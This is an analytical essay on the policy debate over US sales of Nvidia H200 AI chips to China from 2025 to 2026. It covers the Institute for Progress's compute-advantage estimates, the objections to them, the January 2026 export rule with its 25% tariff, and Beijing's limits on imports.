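# The Institute for Progress's case against Nvidia H200 sales to China, and what became of the policy

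## How the United States came to allow H200 sales, August to December 2025

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. Until then, American export controls had prevented chips that powerful from being sold legally in China. One day earlier the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, had argued against such sales in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain at least 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales would cut this to less than seven times.

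IFP works on science policy, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. It says that its money comes from foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and that it accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments. Open Philanthropy recommended $9.3 million in general support over three years.

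Of the report's four authors, Saif Khan had the longest record in government. According to his IFP page, he served as a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, as a senior adviser to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and as counselor for critical and emerging technologies to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department licenses chip exports. Tim Fist, who directs IFP's work on emerging technology, came from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, and before that worked at an AI hardware company, according to his IFP page. Tao Burga had worked on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. IFP lists no government post for Fist or Burga. Georgia Adamson joined from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and is now a senior policy adviser at a Commerce Department centre for AI standards,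 according to her IFP page.

### AI chips and the controls on them

An AI chip does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. It has one or more processor dies, pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them that supply the data. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal values using large amounts of data, and to run the finished model for users (inference). Processor speed usually limits how fast training runs, while inference usually depends more on how fast the memory can supply data.

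Nvidia's recent chip generations are, from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The H200, which dates from 2024, is the best Hopper chip. It has the same processor die as the older H100 but more and faster memory.

Developers train leading AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of chips. In June 2025, Colossus, the cluster run by Elon Musk's xAI, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips. A buyer who can get only weaker chips can therefore make up much of the difference by buying more of them, at some extra cost in networking and electricity. For this reason, IFP gives less weight to a chip's speed than to its price-performance (performance per dollar) and to compute, the total computing power of a country's chips. Banning only the best chip does little to protect the American lead if China can buy unlimited numbers of the next best.

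The first Trump administration restricted sales to China of the tools for making advanced chips, and the Biden administration began restricting sales of AI chips in 2022. Officials feared military use above all. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) also describes a wider aim of keeping the American lead in total computing power as large as possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, rates each chip by its "total processing performance", which is its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the format it calculates in. The H200's rating is almost ten times the threshold for export restrictions.

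China had brought in about 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, so the company had good reason to design chips that complied with them. After Washington tightened the rules in late 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, a Hopper chip with much less processing power. IFP calls the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20, though the speeds it lists for 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 and 296 trillion operations per second, give a ratio of 6.7. The H20 was still good value for some kinds of inference, which made it both saleable and controversial.

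### The H20: stopped, released, then unwanted

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". According to Nvidia's filing (Nvidia 2025), the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. The licence requirement was in practice a ban. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s earlier that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments.

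The ban lasted three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in Washington in July and then travelled to Beijing. In the middle of that month, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant export licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the change to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets. Officials had justified the export control by the danger of a Chinese supercomputer, but it had become, at least in part, something the government would bargain with in trade talks.

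On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. He recalled saying, "I want you to pay us as a country something" (Michigan Public, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, 2025). Trump saw little danger in the H20, which he called "obsolete" and "an old chip that China already has" under another name.

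The legal basis was doubtful from the start. In the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said there was no precedent, "probably because export taxes are unconstitutional". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that export controls should be based on security, not on raising revenue. More than two weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had still published no regulation to put the 15% into force, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter just ended. It thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next if the politics allowed, which at 15% would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million.

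Beijing, meanwhile, had turned against the H20. In July Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" (hidden means of remote access or control) in the chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. The authorities then told Chinese companies to stop buying it. By late October, according to IFP, they had also banned purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP thought Beijing might be pushing buyers towards Chinese chips or holding out for something better from Washington. The evidence from that autumn does not show which, and both could be true.

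### The B30A and Trump's refusal

A better chip was already under discussion. In August, Trump said he would not make a deal on Blackwell, but then said he might if Nvidia "enhanced it in a negative way", The National (2025) reported. He meant reducing its performance by 30% to 50%. Later that month, Kurtenbach reported in *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’* (2025) that Huang had confirmed that a new chip for China was under discussion and that the decision lay with the US government.

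Press reports called the chip the B30A. It would have been half of Nvidia's flagship B300, with one processor die instead of two, four stacks of memory instead of eight, and about half the price. In its October report, IFP pointed out that halving both performance and price leaves performance per dollar almost unchanged, so a Chinese laboratory could buy twice as many chips and build a training cluster equal to an American one for about 20% more money. On that reasoning, halving the performance of each chip protects very little.

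Trump declined to allow Blackwell sales to China, saying "We will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips other than the United States. IFP dates the administration's decision to November. The refusal covered only Blackwell, and that same month sources told Reuters that the administration was considering allowing sales of the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had never weakened for the Chinese market.

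### The announcement and the reasons for it

IFP published its report on Sunday 7 December, near the end of the weeks of deliberation that Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) describes. It expected the administration to decide at an upcoming high-level meeting. On Monday, the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow the exports, and IFP added an editor's note about this at the top of its report. Trump confirmed the news that afternoon on his social media platform, Truth Social.

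Trump gave mostly domestic reasons for the policy. He wrote that it would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers" (quoted in Boak, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*, 2025). He also blamed the Biden administration for making American companies spend billions on "degraded" products "that nobody wanted" (reposted by TrumpDailyPosts, 2025). His main assurance on security was that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon move to Rubin, and that neither was part of the deal.

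The strategic argument came from unnamed officials. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that they saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Blackwells and selling it nothing, and believed that selling nothing would help Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, sell its own (*US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025). The reasoning is roughly that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, and if they cannot buy American ones, they will buy Huawei's. Their engineers would then learn to work with Huawei's software and help improve it, and in time Huawei would compete with Nvidia in other countries too. American sales would deprive Huawei of that home market and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

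Some in the White House thought events had already confirmed this. Albergotti, who broke the story in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2025), reported that they believed the controls had more or less failed, because the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had produced first-rate models despite them and the collapse of H20 sales had given Huawei room to grow.

Nvidia had been making the broader case publicly since the summer. In July Huang said that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning the chips together with the software that developers write for them. In August the company compared the situation with 5G mobile networks, where it said America had lost its leadership. It was also open about its commercial reasons. "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy," Kress said, as Fortune (2025) reported. After the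 announcement Nvidia praised the Commerce Department's vetting of customers as "a thoughtful balance".

Critics disputed the premise that the controls had failed. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had told a Senate subcommittee that without them the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. He cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. A good Chinese model does not show that the controls failed, since they were meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies had, and a company short of chips can still use them well. Another weakness in the Huawei argument is its assumption that Huawei could make enough chips to fill the gap, which IFP disputes directly.

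The justifications for the August and December deals also conflict, because they cannot both apply to the same chip. Trump had defended H20 sales by saying the chip was obsolete. According to Albergotti, the White House chose the H200 because it was powerful enough that Beijing might let it in. A chip that Chinese companies want enough to choose over Huawei's would also add substantially to what they can do, so the case for selling it has to be that making them dependent on it is worth giving them the added compute.

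### What Trump left open

Trump named the H200, limited sales to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and set the government's share at "$25%". A White House official confirmed to Reuters that this meant 25%, which the government would collect as an import tax when the chips passed through the United States for a security review. The same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. The Commerce Department was still working out the details.

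Trump did not say who would count as an approved customer, or what the conditions for "continued strong National Security" would be. It was also unclear whether China would buy the chips. Trump said President Xi Jinping had "responded positively", but Beijing had been telling Chinese companies to avoid American technology, and US licences for the H20 had not guaranteed Chinese orders.

Trump's announcement of 8 December gave no number of chips and no ceiling, which was its largest omission. Yet according to IFP's October report, a White House AI adviser had said that month that the administration would approve only less advanced chips, and only in amounts that preserved the American compute advantage. By that standard, selling ten thousand H200s is a different policy from selling two million, and the announcement was compatible with either.

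## What IFP estimated in December 2025, and the objections

For its December estimate, IFP reused a model it had published six weeks earlier for the B30A. The October version is the better starting point because it is simpler and anyone can check it with a calculator.

### The October model

In its model, IFP compared how much AI computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026, leaving out chips already installed. It measured this in B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300s with the same processing performance. IFP forecast that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, including 4.34 million from Nvidia. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but IFP counted them as American because American companies design them. It assumed that US buyers would get 75% of the chips not sold to China, and buyers in partner countries the other 25%.

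For Chinese production, IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 B300-equivalents from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg, and added half as much again for other Chinese chipmakers. That comes to 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is then:

6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

Now suppose Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output, matching the share of revenue it earned there before the controls. China gains 1.13 million B300-equivalents on top of its own 167,000, or 1.295 million in all. If supply is elastic, meaning that chipmakers can fill the Chinese orders without cutting anyone else's, American buyers still get their 5.17 million:

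5.17 million ÷ 1.295 million ≈ 4.0

If supply is inelastic, sales to China leave fewer chips for other customers, and the ratio falls to 3.3. In IFP's middle scenario, Chinese companies stockpile 45% of Nvidia's planned output, and the United States leads by 2.4 times if supply is elastic and 1.7 times if it is not. China leads, by 1.1 times, only if supply is inelastic and every American chipmaker sells on that scale. That would require companies such as Google and Amazon, which generally rent out their chips, to start selling them to China.

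The estimated advantage is much less certain without exports than with them. Without exports, it is 56x if SemiAnalysis was right about Huawei and 22x if Bloomberg was right. With Nvidia's sales, the two forecasts give similar figures, 4.2x and 3.8x, because the imported chips far exceed what China makes itself.

The 31x figure also assumes that no chips are smuggled. IFP put smuggling at 4% of American output, based on an outside estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Smuggling alone lowers the advantage to 11.7x, so a fall from about 12x to 4x describes what the export decision would do more fairly than a fall from 31x to 4x.

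### Adapting the model to the H200

An H200 provides less computing power per dollar than a Blackwell chip, so in the December version IFP assumed that China would spend the same amount of money and get 70% as much compute. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies, too little to close the gap. It also assumed that China would keep smuggling some Blackwells, since those would still be illegal to buy.

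The other change concerns number formats. A chip can calculate faster but less accurately by storing each number in fewer bits. Blackwell chips can calculate in 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4), while Hopper chips need at least 8. A B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so the size of the American lead depends on whether AI companies can use FP4. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much compute as China in FP8 and 49 times as much in FP4.

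The October estimate of 31x falls between the 21x and 49x figures. It uses BIS's total processing performance rating, which is only 1.5 times as high for a B300 in FP4 as in FP8. Dividing 31 by 1.5 gives about 21. IFP then assumed that 70% of American compute could use 4-bit arithmetic at triple speed, which multiplies the 21x figure by 2.4 and gives roughly 49x.

IFP's estimates for unrestricted H200 sales are not quite consistent. In the summary, the advantage shrinks to between 6.7x and 1.2x. The body gives two ranges, 4.0x to 1.3x and 6.7x to 2.1x, and describes both as cases in which American companies use FP4. IFP's PDF edition has the same wording.

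The first range almost certainly belongs to FP8. In the 26% scenario with elastic supply, no subsidies and smuggling at October's 4%, an FP8 calculation has China gaining about 0.79 million B300-equivalents from H200s, 0.25 million from its own chips (which count for more when the B300 is rated in FP8) and 0.28 million from smuggled Blackwells. The United States gains 5.17 million, or 3.9x as much. The same calculation in FP4 gives 6.6x. Both results are close to IFP's published 4.0x and 6.7x, so the error is in the labels, not the model. The difference between 1.2x and 1.3x at the low end is unexplained but hardly matters.

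### What a dollar buys

The 70% figure comes from IFP's calculation of the cost of matching a B300 training cluster's FP8 performance with H200s. An eight-chip B300 server delivers 36 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second) and an H200 server delivers 16, so the H200 cluster needs 2.25 times as many servers. Each H200 server rents for $22.58 and draws 10.2 kilowatts, while each B300 server rents for $41.24 and draws 15.1 kilowatts.

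| Part of the cluster | H200 cost relative to B300 | Share of B300 cluster's cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1.23 | 71% | 0.87 |
| Networking | 2.25 | 19% | 0.43 |
| Energy | 1.52 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Total | | 100% | 1.45 |

IFP rounds the extra cost to "around 50%". More than half of it is networking, because IFP assumes networking costs rise in line with the number of chips. The calculation also uses cloud rental prices to approximate purchase prices. It predates Trump's 25% charge, which could raise the price of the chips if Nvidia passed it on.

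Running finished models is harder to compare. Nvidia advertised its GB200, a Blackwell system that links 72 chips through a fast connection called NVLink, as 30 times better at inference than the H200. IFP divides that claim by three factors:

- 2, because Nvidia ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8, and AI companies were not yet using FP4 at scale.
- 3.5, because the test needed many chips working closely together, and Nvidia sells the H200 in NVLink groups of only eight. Nvidia's own data show an H200 cluster losing that much efficiency as it grows from eight chips to 64.
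- 2.5, because the H200 is cheaper.

Together these factors come to 17.5, and dividing 30x by that leaves about 1.7x. A separate Nvidia test, with both chips in FP8 and no large NVLink group, showed a 4.3x advantage per chip. Adjusting for price also reduces that to about 1.7x.

Two of these factors are open to question. Dividing by 3.5 assumes that Chinese engineers could link H200s in much larger groups than Nvidia now offers. Nvidia did once market such a system, and Google joined two eight-chip groups of an older Nvidia chip in 2020, but IFP's suggestion that China could do the same is speculative. The price factor also looks generous to the H200. In the rental prices IFP uses for training, a server of B200s, a closely related Blackwell chip, costs only 1.57 times as much as an H200 server. At that ratio, Blackwell would still be about 2.7 times ahead.

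IFP acknowledges that the gap could be larger for big mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. Many leading models work this way. Industry experts told IFP that without large NVLink groups, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times worse value for these models at normal commercial speeds.

SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* compares the two chips on a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, using measurements from May 2026. With both chips in FP8, the B200 produced 1.22 times as much output per dollar at a fairly fast response speed, which supports IFP's claim of near parity. With the B200 in FP4, its advantage was between 3.2 and 3.65 times at every speed the H200 could reach. IFP had argued that a Hopper chip such as the H200 could recover much of this gain by storing a model in 4 bits and calculating in 8. The test did not try that, so it may overstate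 the gap. Still, by mid-2026 FP4 was giving Blackwell owners a real advantage in inference, which made IFP's higher estimates of the American lead more plausible for that use.

The most common defence of the sales is that the H200 is an old chip. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that China would get good American chips but not the best. IFP answers that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, and that developers had used earlier generations to train leading models for about four years. It concedes that Nvidia's move to a new generation every year will probably shorten that period. If FP4 also becomes normal for training, IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would deliver only 20% of a B300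 cluster's performance per dollar. An H200 bought in 2026 is therefore very useful, but it may lose value faster than earlier chips did.

### Whether sales would replace Huawei's chips

The model assumes China will produce 167,000 B300-equivalents no matter how many chips Nvidia sells. Supporters of the sales reject that assumption. Like the administration, ITIF argues that sales would take business from Huawei, and it adds that the revenue would fund American research. It also warns that developers who leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for Huawei's alternative may not come back, because switching is costly.

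IFP replies that Huawei will sell everything it can make anyway. The H200's specifications are modestly better than those of Huawei's Ascend 910C, with about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth, but only 16% more processing power per dollar. The gap in production capacity is much larger, with IFP estimating that the United States and its partners had 170 to 180 times China's capacity to make advanced processor dies in 2025, after adjusting for quality and defective chips. Memory was even scarcer. China's expected output of high-bandwidth memory in 2026 would be enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 55,000 B300-equivalents, so even the 167,000 B300-equivalents in the model depend on stockpiled foreign parts or on better production than IFP could document.

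Beijing can also order Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. ITIF cites China's September 2025 ban on Nvidia purchases as proof that American restrictions had given China what it wanted. The ban fits IFP's argument at least as well, since it shows that the Chinese government will protect Huawei's market even when American chips are available. According to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, Beijing later let a few important AI companies buy H200s while directing others to Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. This weakens the argument that H200 sales would deprive Huawei of customers. It also weakens IFP's scenarios of unrestricted sales, which assumed that China would put no limits on the H200.

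The software argument is harder to dismiss. In a footnote, IFP accepts that a complete ban could push Huawei's scarce chips towards expert users such as DeepSeek, who would do more to improve Huawei's software than state-owned companies. It answers that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, which led to a failed training run, and that better software is of little use without enough chips. That is a good answer for 2026, but over five or ten years it holds only if the United States and its allies keep China from buying the machines that make advanced chips, a condition IFP states openly. A model of one year's production cannot show whether H200 sales in 2026 would weaken Huawei in 2030.

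ITIF also points out that Huawei competes with whole systems, not single chips. Its CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, and its planned Atlas 950 would connect 8,192 chips. IFP had addressed this in October, noting that buyers can also network Nvidia's servers into large clusters and that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much processing per watt as CloudMatrix. Huawei's shortage of chips also limits how many such systems it can build.

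ITIF claims that China has a surplus of computing power. IFP's only direct reply is that Chinese companies keep complaining of a shortage of AI chips. ITIF weakens its own claim by reporting "strong demand for H200 chips among Chinese companies". ITIF also argues that electricity is a tighter limit than chips, but that applies mainly to the United States. China has plenty of power, so additional chips are more useful there.

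### How many chips

Four days after Trump's announcement, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips sold mattered far more than the model. Sales of several million could upend the competition, but a couple of hundred thousand would leave the American lead largely intact. Many of those would only replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad. Because exporters would still need licences, the Commerce Department could limit the quantity and stop shipments at any time.

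IFP's smallest export scenario already involves about two million H200s, so its published results do not test this. To test it, the table below applies IFP's assumptions to smaller sales, with elastic supply, smuggling at 4% and no subsidies. The ratios are approximate and are not IFP's own.

| H200s sold to China in 2026 | US advantage, FP8 | US advantage, FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8x | 11.5x |
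| 300,000 | 8.0x | 10.4x |
| 1 million | 5.6x | 8.4x |
| 2 million | 3.9x | 6.6x |
| 3 million | 3.0x | 5.5x |

Phillips-Robins's argument holds up well here. Selling 300,000 chips would reduce the US advantage by less than a fifth even if none of them replaced a smuggled chip, while selling two million would reduce it by more than half, measured in FP8. The losses are larger if supply can't easily expand, because the H200 competes with Blackwell chips for memory, packaging and similar production lines. IFP calculates that a wafer yields less compute when made into Hopper chips, such as the H200, than when made into Blackwells.

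A government could also choose a ratio and sell only as many chips as would preserve it. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose this in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. They estimate the current American lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, counting all installed chips, and suggest keeping it at about 8 or 9 to 1. They would also limit exports to chips no better than those China can produce in quantity, which would rule out the H200. IFP's December report contains no argument against a cap of this kind. IFP treats a larger lead as always better, because more compute supports more companies, more research and more powerful models in use, and does not say how much of the lead the United States could safely give up.

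A policy based on a ratio would be hard to apply because there is no agreed figure for the present one. Besides Phillips-Robins and Tan's figure, IFP's October report cites a fivefold US lead in AI supercomputing capacity, while ITIF gives the United States 44% of the world's data-centre capacity and China about a quarter, which is less than two to one. These figures measure different things, and the policy would have to settle on one of them. Estimates of Huawei's output vary just as much. Phillips-Robins and Tan contrast the US government's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 with about 800,000 from SemiAnalysis. Part of that gap may come from counting processor dies instead of finished chips, since another account of SemiAnalysis's work puts Huawei's finished chips at only 200,000 to 300,000 because of a memory shortage.

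### A second estimate

That account comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), who made a separate estimate in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's alone and generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026. Even so, Huawei's chips would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, McGuire says such sales would at least triple the computing power China could add domestically in a year.

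McGuire agrees with IFP that Huawei cannot fill the gap, even under more generous assumptions about Huawei's production. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both draw on Huawei's published plans and some of the same forecasts. McGuire also notes that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which Trump had refused to sell. The H200, which Trump approved, is therefore better than the B30A for some inference work.

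All these estimates use national totals. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written before the H200 decision, argues that totals are the wrong measure, because China only needs enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to train a model as good as the best American ones. CSIS thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips. On this view, even a small sale could matter a great deal. By McGuire's count, xAI's Colossus, the largest AI data centre then operating, had the computing power of about 275,000 H200s, so the 300,000 chips that barely change the national ratio would be enough to build another data centre of that size.

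## The January 2026 rule and the chips that were shipped

On 13 January 2026 BIS turned Trump's announcement into a regulation, effective two days later. Until then it had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", and in practice refused them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. Sellers still needed a licence, which BIS could refuse. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, said in the bureau's press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

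### The conditions

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 rates about 15,800 and 4,800, and AMD's slightly faster MI325X is also under both limits. BIS also required that the chip already be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to sit just under the limits, as it did with the H20. The B30A would exceed the processing limit because its rating would be half of a B300's, or about 27,000.

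The seller has to certify the other main conditions:

- The exports will not delay any American order for the seller's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would have made similar or better chips for American users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in processing performance, will not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the product went on sale.
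- No military or intelligence user, and no company on the US trade blacklist, will use the chips, whether on site or over the internet.
- The buyer screens its own customers and secures its buildings, and the seller gives BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory checks every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips.

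Only exports from the United States qualify. The law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that H200s sent to China from another country still face a presumption of denial, as do exports to Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

The laboratory can confirm what a chip is, but to learn who will use it, BIS depends largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the seller. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, warn that buyers can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide the real user, and that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology. BIS promised to check sellers' certificates routinely, but it has little power to inspect data centres in China.

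The cap depends on past American sales, which neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes in enough detail to calculate it. In March 2026 IFP estimated it using sales figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP assumed that roughly half were H200s and that 75% of those were in the United States, which would let Nvidia export about 787,500 H200s. The same method gives AMD about 29,600 MI325Xs, for a total of about 817,000 chips. IFP thought the true limit might be as high as one million. Even if every H200 had gone to an American customer, Nvidia's limit would be only slightly more than a million. The cap will not grow much because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

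A cap of this size rules out the export scenarios in IFP's December report, which started at about two million H200s. On that report's assumptions, a million H200s would still cut the American advantage in FP8 from about 9.8x to 5.6x. IFP's March report estimates the permitted exports at about four times what China could make for itself in 2026, but that multiple depends on a low forecast of Chinese production. With the 167,000 B300-equivalents IFP assumed in December, a million H200s would be only about 1.8 times China's own output. Tang and Tran put the multiple at more than two.

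### How the government collects its 25%

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration taxed the chips as imports. On 14 January it imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips, using the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, and those bound for China would normally never enter the United States. The testing requirement brings them into the country, and the tariff is due when they cross the border. Tang and Tran say the chips are routed through the United States for this reason.

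Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per H200. At that price the tariff would be about $6,750 a chip, and a million chips would bring in $6.75 billion.

It is debatable whether the 25% tariff is really an import tax. The government can argue that it taxes goods entering the country, which the Constitution allows. But the chips enter only because an export rule requires it, they then leave for China, and Trump presented the 25% as the government's share of sales to China. A court that considered the arrangement's purpose could well decide that it is an export tax. However, the companies that pay the tariff have little reason to sue, because they depend on the same government for their licences.

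### What the chips would cost American buyers

BIS required sellers to show that American customers would lose nothing, but it published no method for checking this. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?*, published on 27 March 2026, proposes one that treats the chips Nvidia already had in stock separately from those it would have to make.

For existing stock, IFP found only weak public evidence that sales to China would take chips from American buyers. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. But there were some signs of continuing demand. The typical H200 rental price rose during 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00. The Chinese price of $27,000 was also below the $30,000 to $34,000 American sellers asked online, although some large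 customers could reportedly buy for as little as $17,000.

IFP counts a sale to China as diverting supply if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the Chinese price. Few exports could pass this test. It is stricter than the rule, which concerns delayed orders and does not mention price.

The evidence on new production is much stronger. The H200 competes with better chips for processor manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins the two, and all three were in short supply in 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had said that demand for its 3-nanometre production, which newer AI chips use, was three times its capacity. The H200 uses an older process, but TSMC can convert most of that equipment to 3-nanometre production. All three big memory makers had sold out for the year. In early March Nvidia itself reportedly moved manufacturing capacity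 from the H200 to Rubin chips to meet American demand, which is good evidence that making more of one means making fewer of the other.

The trade-off is most direct with the B200, which uses the same type of memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. In FP8, a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. For each H200, the performance lost divided by the performance China gains is therefore:

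0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

IFP presents this as a maximum. It assumes that the supply of memory is fixed, so every stack in an H200 would otherwise have gone into another chip. If memory makers could produce 40% of the stacks without cutting other orders, the loss would be about equal to China's gain.

Two more assumptions raise the ratio. The calculation counts every lost B200 as a loss to American buyers, although IFP's earlier reports assumed that those buyers get only 75% of the chips not sold to China. Applying that share lowers the ratio to about 1.3. The calculation also assumes that memory is the tightest limit on production. A B200 has two processor dies and an H200 has one, so if dies were the tightest limit, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, and the ratio would be 1.1 before any other adjustment.

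IFP's ratios for some other American chips are higher, up to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. But those chips use different memory stacks, so memory makers would have to change their production before any diversion. IFP expects them to make that change only if Chinese demand for the H200 lasts.

None of this overturns IFP's main point. With factories full, making H200s for China means making fewer of the better chips, though the exact loss is uncertain. This tradeoff also makes the supply certificate very hard to give honestly for newly made H200s, because the rule forbids exports that would delay any American order for Blackwell or Rubin chips, and Huang had told customers and investors that Nvidia would be short of both.

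### Orders, production and Beijing's limits

By January Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, with roughly as much computing power in total as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Huang said the company had "fired up" its supply chain, and by early March it had made about 250,000 more. It then halted production while it waited for Beijing to allow the imports. In mid-March Huang said that Nvidia had obtained Chinese approvals and would resume production.

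Accounts differ on whether Beijing approved H200 imports. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that the Chinese government authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance while other companies waited. It adds that customers had not yet placed purchase orders under these approvals, which suggests that many of the two million "orders" were closer to requests. But Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026) said in mid-June that Beijing had still not approved any H200 imports. The most likely explanation is that Beijing gave permission in principle and then held back clearance for deliveries. That would also explain why H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

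Beijing also attached conditions. It reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and in some cases tied import approval to purchases of Chinese chips in a 70-to-30 ratio. According to Bresnick, data-centre operators had instructions to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials wanted AI companies to run finished models on Chinese chips, and were considering H200s for advanced research and development.

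Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University, draw on Chinese state media and other commentary close to policymakers to describe the debate behind this caution. The case for buying was that Chinese companies had the engineers and the ideas but too little computing power, which slowed training and limited how widely they could offer their models. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had acknowledged the gap in high-end chips.

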